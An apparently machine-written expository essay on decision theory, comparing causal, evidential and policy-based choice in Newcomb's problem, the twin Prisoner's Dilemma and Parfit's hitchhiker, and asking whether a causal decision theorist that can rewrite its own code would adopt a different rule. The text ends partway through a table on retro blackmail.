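# Whether rational agents can arise from less rational ones through self-modification, evolution and learning

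## The decision problems and the two standards of rational choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among the available acts, given its beliefs and aims. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. On the usual account, a rational agent maximises expected utility. It assigns each possible outcome a utility, which is a number that measures how much it wants that outcome. For each act, it multiplies each outcome's utility by how probable the outcome is if it performs the act, and adds up the results. It then picks the act with the highest total.

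The way an agent chooses can change. A program can rewrite its own code, and a person can cultivate a habit. Natural selection replaces one kind of agent with another over generations, while learning from reward changes a single agent as it acts. An agent that chooses badly might therefore become one that chooses well, or be replaced by one. Whether this happens depends partly on what counts as choosing badly. Decision theorists disagree about that most sharply in cases where somebody predicts the agent's choice and acts on the prediction.

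### Newcomb's problem, the copied player and the hitchhiker

The physicist William Newcomb devised the first puzzle in which the two standards lead to different choices, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record forecast the agent's choice. She put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents.

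| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column of the table, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. Yet nearly everyone who took one box in the past received $1 million, compared with $1,000 for nearly everyone who took both.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players who cannot communicate. Each either cooperates or defects. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a single round between a deterministic agent and an exact copy of it, with these payoffs (the agent's own comes first):

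| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two players run the same reasoning on the same inputs, so they make the same choice, and the outcomes that pay 3 and 0 never occur. But neither player's choice causes the other's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis saw in the late 1970s that a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins gives each player a Newcomb problem. Like the contents of box B, the twin's choice is closely correlated with what the agent does, but the agent cannot causally affect it.

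Parfit's hitchhiker is named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, who described a motorist stranded in the desert and unable to lie convincingly. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) adds numbers to the story. A driver offers a traveller dying in the desert a lift to the city if he promises to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and give it to her. She cannot enforce the promise once they arrive, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy, and she drives off alone if she concludes that he would not pay. Dying is as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. The question is whether he should pay if she takes him to the city.

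When the rescued traveller decides whether to hand over $1,000, he is already in the city and knows that his life has been saved, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem must choose while box B is still closed, without knowing what it contains. The payment is the only thing the traveller has left to settle.

### Three ways to choose

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news. If x is what the agent has observed so far, and o ranges over the possible outcomes, the value of an act a is

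EU(a) = Σ P(o | x, a) × U(o)

where P(o | x, a) is the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome, given the observation and the act. Take a predictor who is right 99% of the time. One-boxing is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box. The predictor need not be anywhere near this good. With these payoffs one-boxing comes out ahead as soon as her accuracy passes 50.05%.

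Against an exact copy, the evidential reasoner expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. If the copy is imperfect and makes the same choice with probability m, the reasoner expects 2m from cooperating and m + 3(1 − m) from defecting, so it cooperates whenever m exceeds three quarters.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The formula differs in one place:

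EU(a) = Σ P(o | x, do(a)) × U(o)

The notation do(a) comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. To evaluate it, the agent sets its act to a, carries the change through to everything the act causally affects, and leaves everything else at its present probability. Lewis wrote a version without do(a), Σ P(K) × U(K and a), in which each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does.

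In Newcomb's problem, the choice does not affect the prediction. If p is the agent's probability that box B is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 on average and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth more for every p, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes, and a competent predictor will have left box B empty. The same reasoning applies to the copied player. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 2p on average and defecting yields 2p + 1, so both players defect and get 1 each.

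Causal decision theorists have a reason for accepting this. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses a story that tobacco companies once promoted, in which a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Suppose smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10, and the chance of cancer is 80% for someone who smokes and 20% for someone who does not. Smoking then has an evidential expected utility of 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, against −2 for abstaining. An evidential decision theorist abstains, although he is certain that abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer. A causal decision theorist smokes and is better off by 1 than if he had abstained, whether or not he has the gene. Some evidential theorists reply that a person who feels the craving already has evidence of the gene, and that smoking adds no more. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject EDT for other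 reasons, think the story is too confused to settle anything. But many philosophers stay with CDT because of the worry behind the story, that people should not give up something good merely because giving it up would be a good sign.

Under both theories, the traveller refuses to pay when he reaches the cash machine. Paying cannot cause the rescue, and it gives him no new evidence of it, because his observation x already includes the fact that he is in the city. By either formula, paying is worth −$1,000 and refusing is worth $0. He could foresee this in the desert, so any promise he made there to pay would have been a lie, and the driver would very probably have caught it.

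Policy selection starts from a different object. A policy is a complete mapping from what an agent might observe to what it would then do. The hitchhiker's policies include "if I reach the city, pay" and "if I reach the city, refuse". The agent ranks whole policies, written π, from a standpoint that precedes the observations:

V(π) = Σ P₀(o | do(π)) × U(o)

Here P₀ is the prior, the probabilities held at that standpoint. The agent finds the policy with the highest V, and when it later observes x, it performs the act that policy assigns to x without recalculating in light of x. Theorists call such an agent updateless, after the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea of choosing by policy to the philosopher David Gauthier.

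The updateless traveller pays, because he compares policies from his position in the desert. If his policy is to pay, the driver believes him 99 times in 100 and he loses $1,000, while once in 100 she misjudges him and he dies, which counts as a loss of $1,000,000. The expected value of this policy is 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990. If his policy is to refuse, he survives only when she fails to spot the lie, and the expected value is −$990,000.

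The same calculation favours one-boxing if it is made before the predictor examines the agent, because the agent's policy still affects what she puts in the box. In the game against a copy, the calculation favours cooperating if it is made before the copying, because both players then inherit the chosen policy, and a policy of cooperating yields 2. If the agent chooses its policy only after the copying and still counts only causal effects, it defects as before, because changing its own policy no longer changes the copy's.

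The table below lists the results, assuming that the predictor and the driver are both 99% accurate and that the policy is fixed before the prediction, the copying or the driver's offer.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | Best policy, fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes; $11,000 on average | Takes box B; $990,000 | Takes box B; $990,000 |
| Dilemma against a copy | Defects; 1 | Cooperates; 2 | Cooperates; 2 |
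| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuses; −$990,000 | Refuses; −$990,000 | Pays; −$10,990 |

### Where the two standards agree and where they part

These rules rest on two standards of choice. Under the ex post standard, the right act is the best one given what the agent now knows. CDT and EDT both apply this standard but differ on how to calculate an act's expected utility. Under the ex ante standard, the right act is the one that belongs to the best policy, judged before the agent makes its observation.

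In everyday life nobody has to choose between the standards. For example, a commuter hears a forecast each morning that predicts rain on 40% of days. It rains on 80% of those days and on 10% of the others. She loses 2 units of utility by carrying an umbrella and 10 by getting wet. When the forecast is for rain, she loses 2 by carrying and 8 on average by going without, so she carries. When it is for dry weather, she loses 2 by carrying and 1 on average by going without, so she leaves the umbrella at home. She can also compare policies in advance. Her average daily loss is 2 if she always carries, 3.8 if she never does, 4.4 if she carries only when the forecast is for dry weather, and 1.4 if she carries only when it is for rain. The best policy therefore consists of the same acts that were best each morning.

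This is no accident of the numbers. In cases like the commuter's, the value of a policy breaks up into one term for each observation:

V(π) = Σ P(x) × (expected utility of doing π(x) after seeing x)

Each term contains only one of the agent's acts, so maximizing each term also maximizes the sum. The formula holds provided that the policy does not affect how probable each observation is and that what follows an observation depends only on the act the agent performs there. EDT and CDT usually agree in such cases too. Yudkowsky and Soares show that they agree whenever the act itself causes every correlation between the act and the rest of the situation. For example, both recommend the same choice to a student who is deciding whether to study to raise her chance of passing.

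The hitchhiker's case violates the condition on probabilities because his policy affects his chance of reaching the city, which is 99% if his policy is to pay and 1% if it is to refuse. Refusing would leave him $1,000 better off in the city but makes it very unlikely that he gets there. A calculation that starts in the city takes his arrival as given, so it leaves out the policy's larger effect, which is on his chance of arriving.

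A variant of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, shows this with no life at stake. Both boxes are now transparent, and the predictor fills box B only if she expects the agent to take box B alone when both boxes are full. An agent who sees the million knows what each act would pay, and takes both boxes if it follows either CDT or EDT. As a policy, however, taking only box B when it is full and both boxes when B is empty is worth $990,010, while always taking both is worth $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem has exactly the same structure as the hitchhiker's, though many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. They conclude that intuition is a poor guide here. The hitchhiker, however, owes a debt to somebody who saved his life, which may account for some of the difference.

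The other condition can also fail when what an agent receives after one observation depends on what it would have done after a different one. The standard example is a problem called counterfactual mugging.

In the original Newcomb's problem and in the game against a copy, the agent sees nothing informative between the earlier standpoint and the choice, but its causal position changes. Before the prediction, its policy can influence the contents of box B, and afterwards nothing can. A causal reasoner therefore chooses differently under the two standards, while an evidential reasoner one-boxes under both.

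Soares and Fallenstein note that an agent that chooses a policy can always imitate one that responds to each observation separately, because responding separately is itself a policy, but the reverse does not hold. An agent that chooses a policy and has accurate beliefs therefore never does worse than the other by the ex ante measure. But the argument assumes that the ex ante measure is the right way to judge whether an act is rational, which is the point in dispute.

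### What "less rational" means

By the ex ante standard, the causal decision theorist fails in all three problems. He gets less of what he wants than he would have with another policy, and an agent that follows that policy would count as more rational.

Defenders of CDT reject that verdict. They hold that the two-boxer made no mistake, because with the boxes in front of him he took the larger of the two sums on offer. The one-boxer left $1,000 behind, so if he found a million in box B, he could have had $1,001,000. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares one-boxers to people who fly business class; they are richer than other passengers, but not because they fly business class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, even though the act of one-boxing is irrational when the moment comes. Yudkowsky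 and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what people will choose, not to how they reason, so anybody can get the million by predictably taking one box.

Philosophers have not settled the matter. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0% of professional philosophers chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

Both camps accept that causal decision theory (CDT) can favour acquiring a policy whose individual acts it would condemn. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines people who can make resolutions they cannot later reconsider. If a causal decision theorist with this ability knows that a predictor is about to examine him, he has an ordinary causal reason to resolve to take one box, since his resolution will cause the predictor to put the million in it. He has no such reason to resolve against smoking in the tobacco companies'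 story, because no resolution would remove the gene. If the ex ante standard is correct, an agent who acquires a policy like one-boxing has become more rational. If the causal ex post standard is correct, he has sensibly made himself into someone who will act irrationally for a large reward.

### Four ways to come by a policy

The hitchhiker can get to the city by several routes, and each leaves a different sort of agent standing at the cash machine.

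He might commit himself to paying by lodging $2,000 with a third party who keeps it if he defaults. Refusing would then cost him $2,000 and paying $1,000, so he would pay under CDT, EDT or any other sensible rule. This changes his payoffs but not how he chooses. However, it requires a third party and usually money up front, and both are hard to find in a desert.

He might instead rewrite himself. Refusing to pay in the city would still save him $1,000, but the agent who arrives there, the successor, no longer decides by comparing the payoffs of paying and refusing. The original agent designed the successor by his original rule, causal decision theory, because of the effect the change would have on the driver. To do this, he must foresee the problem, be able to alter himself, and have time to do so before she makes up her mind.

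Selection works without foresight. Suppose some travellers in a population are inclined to pay and others are not, and they cross a desert where drivers are good at telling from a traveller's face whether he will pay. The payers mostly survive and the others mostly die, so after some generations most travellers are payers, although none of them chose to become one. Selection here favours survival and reproduction, which may or may not coincide with what the travellers themselves want.

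Training changes a single agent over many trials. After each trial, a reward strengthens or weakens the tendencies that led to it. What the agent learns depends on which events the reward covers. An agent whose reward covers only what happens in the city learns that paying costs $1,000 every time. If the reward covers the whole journey and the drivers respond to the agent's actual tendencies, the agent can learn that travellers who pay are the ones who get a lift.

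## Why a causal decision theorist would rewrite itself

A causal decision theorist facing the two boxes takes both, because the prediction has already been made. If he decides before the prediction, the same rule leads him to a policy of taking only one.

Suppose a program follows CDT and can edit its own code. At time t it learns that a predictor will read its code in an hour and then fill box B or leave it empty. The program can leave its code as it is, or install a successor that still maximises causal expected utility in general but takes only box B in Newcomb's problem. This choice is an act like any other, so the program compares the options by the expected utility of what each would cause.

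The code will determine which boxes the agent takes, and the predictor will read the same code. At time t neither event has happened yet, so the edit can causally affect both.

Let p be the predictor's accuracy, whichever code she reads. A one-boxing successor finds the million with probability p, so it expects p × $1,000,000. A two-boxing successor is sure of $1,000 and finds the million only if the predictor errs, so it expects $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. The gain from the rewrite is the difference:

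2p × $1,000,000 − $1,001,000

The expected gain from the rewrite is positive once the predictor's accuracy, p, exceeds 0.5005. With a predictor who is right 60% of the time, the rewrite is worth $199,000, and with one who is right 99% of the time, it is worth $979,000. The threshold depends on the ratio of the two prizes. If the hidden prize were only ten times the visible one, p would have to exceed 0.55.

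*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) derives the same threshold, from the same two sums, for an evidential decision theorist in front of the boxes. But for him p is the probability that the prediction matches his choice, whatever explains the match, while for the agent editing its code p has to reflect how the edit would affect the prediction. Neal describes a predictor who sorts people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and bases her predictions on what people in each category have chosen before. She could be accurate enough for an evidential decision theorist to take one box. Yet an agent that rewrote itself would stay in the same category and get the same prediction, so it would lose $1,000 and gain nothing.

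Even a small chance of meeting a predictor can justify the rewrite. If the agent thinks it has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting a predictor who is 99% accurate, the rewrite is worth about 98 cents, and the agent will make it if editing costs less than that. This assumes that the agent doesn't think it is equally likely to meet a predictor who pays two-boxers instead.

Rewriting itself is similar to what Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast, but Yudkowsky points out that the motives differ. Ulysses expects the Sirens to change what he wants. The causal decision theorist expects no such change, since it prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 both before and after the prediction. It gives up the extra $1,000 to influence the predictor. The rewrite is therefore useless if the predictor cannot detect it, whereas Ulysses could bind himself in secret.

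The argument also assumes that the agent cares only about outcomes. Isaac Asimov once said that he would take only box A, which contains $1,000. Yudkowsky imagines a similar causal decision theorist, so proud of its clear thinking that no amount of money would persuade it to change its decision rule. This agent keeps the rule only because it assigns enormous utility to keeping it.

### Before and after the copying

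The argument also works without a predictor. Soares and Fallenstein apply it to an agent about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The agent has two chances to rewrite itself, one before it is copied and one after.

| Time | Event | What a causal decision theorist does |
|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | The agent may rewrite itself | Rewrites itself to cooperate, expecting 2 instead of 1 |
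| t = 2 | The copying takes place | |
| t = 3 | Each player may rewrite itself | Leaves its code alone, if it did not change it at t = 1 |
| t = 4 | The two players meet | Defects, if it is still following CDT |

At t = 1 the agent knows that both players will run whatever code it settles on, so CDT favours giving up CDT.

Suppose the agent missed that chance. At t = 3, nothing it does can affect the copy, so rewriting itself to cooperate looks like a loss of 1, however likely the copy is to cooperate. But the copy is reasoning the same way at the same moment, so if either player rewrote itself, both would, and each would get 2. The agent may know this, but under CDT this doesn't affect its choice, because neither edit causes the other.

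The reasoning at t = 3 would be sound for an outside programmer who could change only one player's code after the copying, a case Soares and Fallenstein imagine. The programmer should make that player defect, because defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does. The agent at t = 3 reasons as if it were this programmer, but the other player can also edit itself and will do so in the same way.

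The rewrite at t = 1 is worth making only if it also governs later edits. Suppose the successor cooperated in the game but still used CDT to decide on changes to its own code. At t = 3 it would calculate that removing the cooperative instruction gains it 1, so it would remove it, and the copy would do the same.

The agent wants a high payoff and maximises expected utility throughout the period from t = 1 to t = 3. Soares and Fallenstein explain the reversal by pointing out that maximising expected utility requires both a set of preferences and a method for working out what would happen if the agent took each possible action. They call this combination an optimisation target.

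Under CDT, an agent considers only what its present act can cause. At t = 1 that includes the copy's behaviour, but at t = 3 it no longer does, so the agent's target changes even though its preferences stay the same. At t = 1 the agent can foresee this change, and by its present target it has good reason to prevent it. Soares and Fallenstein, who write about the design of AI systems, conclude that giving a system the right preferences is not enough. An intelligent system has an incentive to get better at hitting its current target but, by default, no incentive to exchange that target for a better one.

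### Theories that do not recommend themselves

Philosophers noticed the problem well before researchers applied it to programs. Soares and Fallenstein credit Skyrms (1982) with observing that choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision problem. They describe CDT as "unstable under reflection", or "not self-recommending", terms they take from Skyrms and from Meacham (2010). An agent is reflectively stable if it would keep its decision rule even if it could replace it, and a causal decision theorist who expects to meet a predictor would not keep its rule.

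According to Soares and Fallenstein, Burgess (2004) explained that under CDT, agents should pay for the chance to commit themselves. By the calculations above, an agent about to face the 99% predictor would pay up to $979,000 for the ability to rewrite itself, and an agent about to be copied would sacrifice up to one unit of utility.

People will also give something up to commit themselves in dealings with each other, as in a game that Yudkowsky takes from Edward McClennen (1985). The first player either trusts the second or plays safe. The second player sees this move and then either exploits the first or refrains. Exploiting gets the second player 4 rather than 3 if the first trusts him, and 2 rather than 1 if the first plays safe, so he exploits either way. The first player foresees this and plays safe, and both get 2. If the second player could visibly give up the option of exploiting,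 the first would do best to trust him, and the second would get 3. Even if the device for doing this reduced his payoff by 0.2, he would get 2.8, which is more than the 2 he gets without it.

McClennen concluded that it is better to be a resolute agent, who can stick to a resolution, than one who keeps spending resources on commitment devices. Yudkowsky thinks it is better still to use a decision rule that makes resolutions unnecessary. A causal decision theorist has to foresee each problem and act in time, while an agent with the right rule can work out what to do when the problem arises.

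### A sequence of choices known to be worse

In the copying timeline, an event between the two chances to rewrite changes what the agent can cause. Arif Ahmed, a defender of evidential decision theory, argued in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) that CDT can go wrong over a sequence of choices even without such an event between them.

Ahmed attacks the simplest defence of two-boxing, which rests on the principle that nobody should choose an act if he knows that a particular alternative would leave him better off. Ahmed holds that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts, and that CDT violates it for sequences. Schwarz sets out the argument in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, using Ahmed's case of Newcomb insurance.

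The transparent box is now empty, and box B holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take one box, and nothing otherwise. After the agent has taken one box or both, but before it looks inside box B, it must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that the prediction was right wins $25 or loses $75. A bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The totals are:

| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
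|---|---|---|
| One box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

A causal decision theorist who plans ahead reasons backward from the bet. By then it will be nearly certain that the predictor was right, so it will bet that she was. With a predictor of accuracy R, this bet is worth 100R − 75 dollars, which is positive whenever R exceeds 0.75. Knowing how it will bet, the agent then considers the boxes. If it thinks she expected it to take one box, it takes one and expects to gain $125 instead of $25. If it thinks she expected it to take two, it takes both and expects to gain $25 instead of losing $75.

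Either way, it ends up with a plan that is worse than another plan in the table, whatever the prediction was. Whether the agent takes one box or two, betting that she was right pays $50 less than making the other choice of boxes and betting that she was wrong. The agent knows this in advance. Ahmed concludes that the principle behind two-boxing is "completely unmotivated".

Schwarz replies that the principle is plausible for single acts because an agent should do as well as it can with what it controls, and that this reason doesn't support the version for sequences. An agent choosing between boxes does not yet control its later bet, so it should treat that bet as it would treat somebody else's act. Two strangers who defect against each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma know that they would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about. Schwarz concedes that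 the result is strange. The agent learns nothing new between the boxes and the bet, and its desires stay the same. Yet under CDT it should bet that the predictor was wrong if it makes both choices at once, and that she was right if it makes them one after the other. He accepts the difference because he thinks choosing a plan presupposes control over both steps.

That answers Ahmed on behalf of an agent that really lacks this control. An agent that can rewrite itself before touching the boxes has it, and can choose a whole strategy. Neal examines what CDT would then recommend. CDT rules out both strategies that include a bet on the predictor being right, since each is worse than another strategy in every case, but it doesn't settle which of the other two to choose. If the agent leans towards taking two boxes, it comes to think that the predictor expected this, so one box looks better, at $75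 against −$25. If it leans towards one box, it comes to think that she expected one, so two boxes look better, at $175 against $75.

Neal argues that an agent deliberating in this way would go back and forth until its final choice was effectively random. No ordinary predictor could foresee such a choice as accurately as the puzzle requires, so he thinks Newcomb insurance could not arise by realistic means. He allows for a fantastic version, in which the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts so closely that the agent cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation. Its choice may then cause the prediction. In that version, whether the agent chooses a whole strategy or one step at a time, CDT recommends taking one box and betting that the predictor was right, which is worth nearly $125.

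The timing of the agent's self-modification matters here as much as it did in the copying case. Neal's unstable agent picks its strategy after an ordinary predictor has finished. Suppose instead that the agent fixes both steps before a 90% accurate predictor reads its code. Taking one box and betting that the predictor was right is then worth 0.9 × $125 − 0.1 × $75 = $105. The other strategies in the table are worth $75, $25 and −$5, in order. The agent commits to the $105 strategy and has no reason to waver. For any given prediction, taking two boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong would still pay $50 more, but an agent with that policy would usually get the less favourable prediction. Ahmed's complaint therefore has no force against a causal decision theorist that commits early enough.

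### Whatever the predictor rewards

The argument for rewriting doesn't show that the successor reasons better. The causal decision theorist adopts one-boxing because somebody will pay it to do so, and it would adopt other habits for the same reason.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a problem he calls the Alphabetical Box. Box A holds $1,000 and box B holds $2,000. A superintelligence that can read the agent's thoughts will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent picks the box that comes first alphabetically, and picks it for that reason. Taking box A to save the child doesn't qualify, because the agent is still reasoning about consequences. A human parent might be unable to comply. A program could edit its code so that, for one hour on a certain date, it chooses between labelled boxes alphabetically without considering the consequences. Any sensible agent would make this edit. In a milder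 version, box A contains a million dollars if and only if a predictor believes the agent will choose alphabetically, so the agent edits itself to get the money.

If agents that always chose the alphabetically first option got the greatest reward in every decision, a causal decision theorist who foresaw this would rewrite itself to choose that way. It would then stay that way, because if asked to pick a decision theory from a list, it would pick "alphabetical", which Yudkowsky says no other decision theory precedes in the alphabet. An agent can therefore be reflectively stable and still choose absurdly.

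Yudkowsky does not count the Alphabetical Box against maximising expected utility, because its superintelligence rewards a way of thinking. He excludes such cases by defining a class of "decision-determined" problems, in which the mechanism that produces the payoffs depends on no property of the agent except what it chooses in decisions it faces at some point in the problem. The mechanism may involve chance, and it may respond to a choice before the agent makes it, as a predictor does, but it may not respond to the agent's genes, name or method of reasoning. Newcomb's problem qualifies if the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take. Nozick's original version does not, because his predictor leaves box B empty if she expects the agent to decide by flipping a coin.

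In a narrower class of problems, which Yudkowsky calls "action-determined", the mechanism responds only to acts the agent has already performed. He grants that no agent can outdo a causal decision theorist on these problems.

He then imagines an agent, Gloria, who knows the mechanism of whatever decision-determined problem she faces. She works out what agents disposed to make each choice can expect to receive, and makes the choice with the highest expected payoff. Reena is a causal decision theorist who can make resolutions that she cannot later break. She expects to face problems of this kind but does not know which ones, so she cannot resolve on a particular act. She can, however, resolve to do whatever Gloria would do in any problem that is decision-determined but not action-determined. Because the two already choose alike in action-determined problems, this one resolution turns Reena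 into Gloria.

Gloria is a special case of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, under which an agent treats its choice as the output of a computation that a copy or a predictor may also be running. Yudkowsky claims that a causal or evidential decision theorist who could modify itself would choose to imitate a timeless one on a large class of problems. He works this out for decision-determined problems whose mechanism the agent knows.

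The claim covers evidential decision theorists because they too can wish for a different rule. In a problem Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda, subjects in a trial drink one of two sodas, assigned at random with equal chances. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other for vanilla. Everyone who drank the soda that creates the desire for chocolate later receives $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. In past trials, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda. When choosing an ice cream after drinking the soda, an evidential decision theorist values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so he eats chocolate. Before drinking, however, committing to either flavour gives him no evidence about which soda he will get, so committing to chocolate is worth $500,000 and committing to vanilla $501,000. If he can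 rewrite himself at that point, he becomes someone who eats vanilla, as Gloria does.

Yudkowsky's argument is less formal than his definitions. He says he knows of no general method for calculating the expected utility of a whole decision algorithm, so he has to compare algorithms one problem at a time. An agent that prefers a one-boxing patch to its present code may also prefer some third algorithm to both, he notes. Soares and Fallenstein reach a narrower conclusion about the successor. On their account, a causal decision theorist has no reason to extend Reena's resolution to predictions made before the rewrite.

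## Which predictions the rewritten agent takes into account

The agent that a causal decision theorist would turn itself into is called "son of CDT". According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, whether this successor takes one box or both depends on which program the predictor examined. It takes one box if she examined the successor itself. It takes both if she examined the original agent and worked out from it which successor it would build and how that successor would choose.

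Soares and Fallenstein give the rule behind this behaviour. If the rewrite happens at time t, then from t onwards the successor does whatever would have been best by a causal calculation made at t. That calculation attributes to the successor's policy all the effects that the rewrite can cause, and only those. It therefore treats predictions causally downstream of the rewrite as under the policy's control and all other predictions as fixed, even if they are perfect forecasts of what the successor will do.

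The successor therefore does well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after t and badly in those that began before. Soares and Fallenstein point out that anyone with a copy of the original code can, at any later date, put the agent into a problem that began in its causal past, so the flaw continues to matter.

### Two causal graphs

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows how to draw the difference. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. A mechanised causal graph gives each variable a second node, its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism for an agent's decision is the agent's decision rule.

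In Newcomb's problem, let D be the agent's act, P the prediction and U the payoff. D\* is the agent's decision rule, P\* is the mechanism that produces the prediction, and S is the agent's original source code.

```
Predictor reads the new code:
    S  → D* → D → U
    D* → P* → P → U

Predictor reads the old code:
    S  → D* → D → U
    S  → P* → P → U
```

The graphs differ only in the arrow into P\*. With the new code, this arrow comes from the successor's decision rule, and with the old code, from the agent's original source code.

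A causal decision theorist in front of the boxes intervenes on its act, D. This cuts the arrow from D\* to D and leaves the prediction unchanged, so the agent takes both boxes in either graph. When the agent modifies itself, it chooses a rule, D\*, rather than an act, so it intervenes on D\* and cuts the arrow from S. The modification affects the payoff through the act, and also through the prediction if the predictor reads the new code rather than the old. Son of CDT keeps choosing as if it were intervening on D\*, however long ago the rewrite took place.

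MacDermott and colleagues use a graph like the old-code one for the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins who run the same source code. Their "updateless CDT" intervenes on the rule and ignores what the agent has since observed. An agent following it takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and also in the transparent version after seeing the million, but defects against its twin. In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, changing the rule means that the agent imagines its source code producing a different result everywhere it runs, including inside the predictor's calculation. A prediction from the old code then changes along with the rule, so the agent takes one box in both graphs.

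One advantage of the causal version is that an experiment could in principle establish the facts it relies on. MacDermott and colleagues suggest assigning decision rules to agents at random and recording how they fare. If the experimenter assigned the rules before the predictor read the agents' code, the one-boxers would end up far richer. If the experimenter assigned them after the predictor had finished reading the old code, the one-boxers would find the million no more often than the two-boxers and would end up $1,000 poorer. In both cases, Son of CDT favors the rule that does better in the experiment. Nobody has yet described an experiment that would show what happens when an algorithm produces a different result everywhere it runs, and MacDermott and colleagues count this against functional decision theory.

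### When the successor cannot tell which code the predictor read

Suppose the predictor is always right, and the successor knows only that she read the old code with probability q. At the moment of modification, the agent compares a successor that takes one box in this situation with one that takes both. If the predictor reads the new code, which has probability 1 − q, the one-boxing successor causes her to put in the million. If she has the old code, the contents are fixed. In either case one-boxing gives up the visible $1,000. The advantage of one-boxing is therefore

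(1 − q) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

Taking one box has an expected advantage of $499,000 when q, the successor's probability that the predictor read the old code, is one half. The advantage reaches zero when q is 0.999, so the successor takes one box unless q is higher than that. A less accurate predictor lowers this threshold only slightly, to 0.995 if she is right 60% of the time.

If the successor can tell which code the predictor read, it takes one box only when she read the new code. This is an improvement by the causal calculation, because the successor no longer gives up $1,000 when the contents are fixed. If q is one half, the ability to tell is worth $500 on average, so a causal decision theorist would pay up to $500 to build it in.

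The ability to tell readings of the old code from readings of the new would lose the agent money. A predictor who reads the old code can foresee the rewrite and its consequences. If the successor cannot tell the readings apart, it takes one box every time, so she fills the box whichever code she reads, and the successor always gets $1,000,000. If it can tell them apart, it gets $1,000,000 from readings of the new code and $1,000 from readings of the old, an average of $500,500 if the two are equally common. The causal decision theorist can work this out but will still pay for the ability, because it doesn't think the purchase affects what a reader of the old code has foreseen.

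### Ordinary blackmail and retro blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein describe a case with larger sums at stake, in which an artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher obtains the agent's source code and can use it to predict the agent's behaviour perfectly. He has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and only a payment of $100 million from the agent will stop it. The researcher is honest and averse to risk, so he releases the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay.

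Once the virus is out, a causal decision theorist pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. He would not have released it against an agent that was sure to refuse.

If the agent sees the danger before the researcher obtains its code, CDT recommends rewriting itself to refuse payment, because this causes the researcher to read a program that refuses, which saves $100 million. The successor, Son of CDT, therefore resists this kind of blackmail and would refuse to pay even if it found that the researcher had released the virus by mistake.

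In what Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the researcher uses the agent's original code to predict what it will do. The agent knows this, and it can rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. He knows it can do this and takes it into account in his prediction.

| Successor's policy | Researcher reads the new code | Researcher reads the original code |
|---|---|---|
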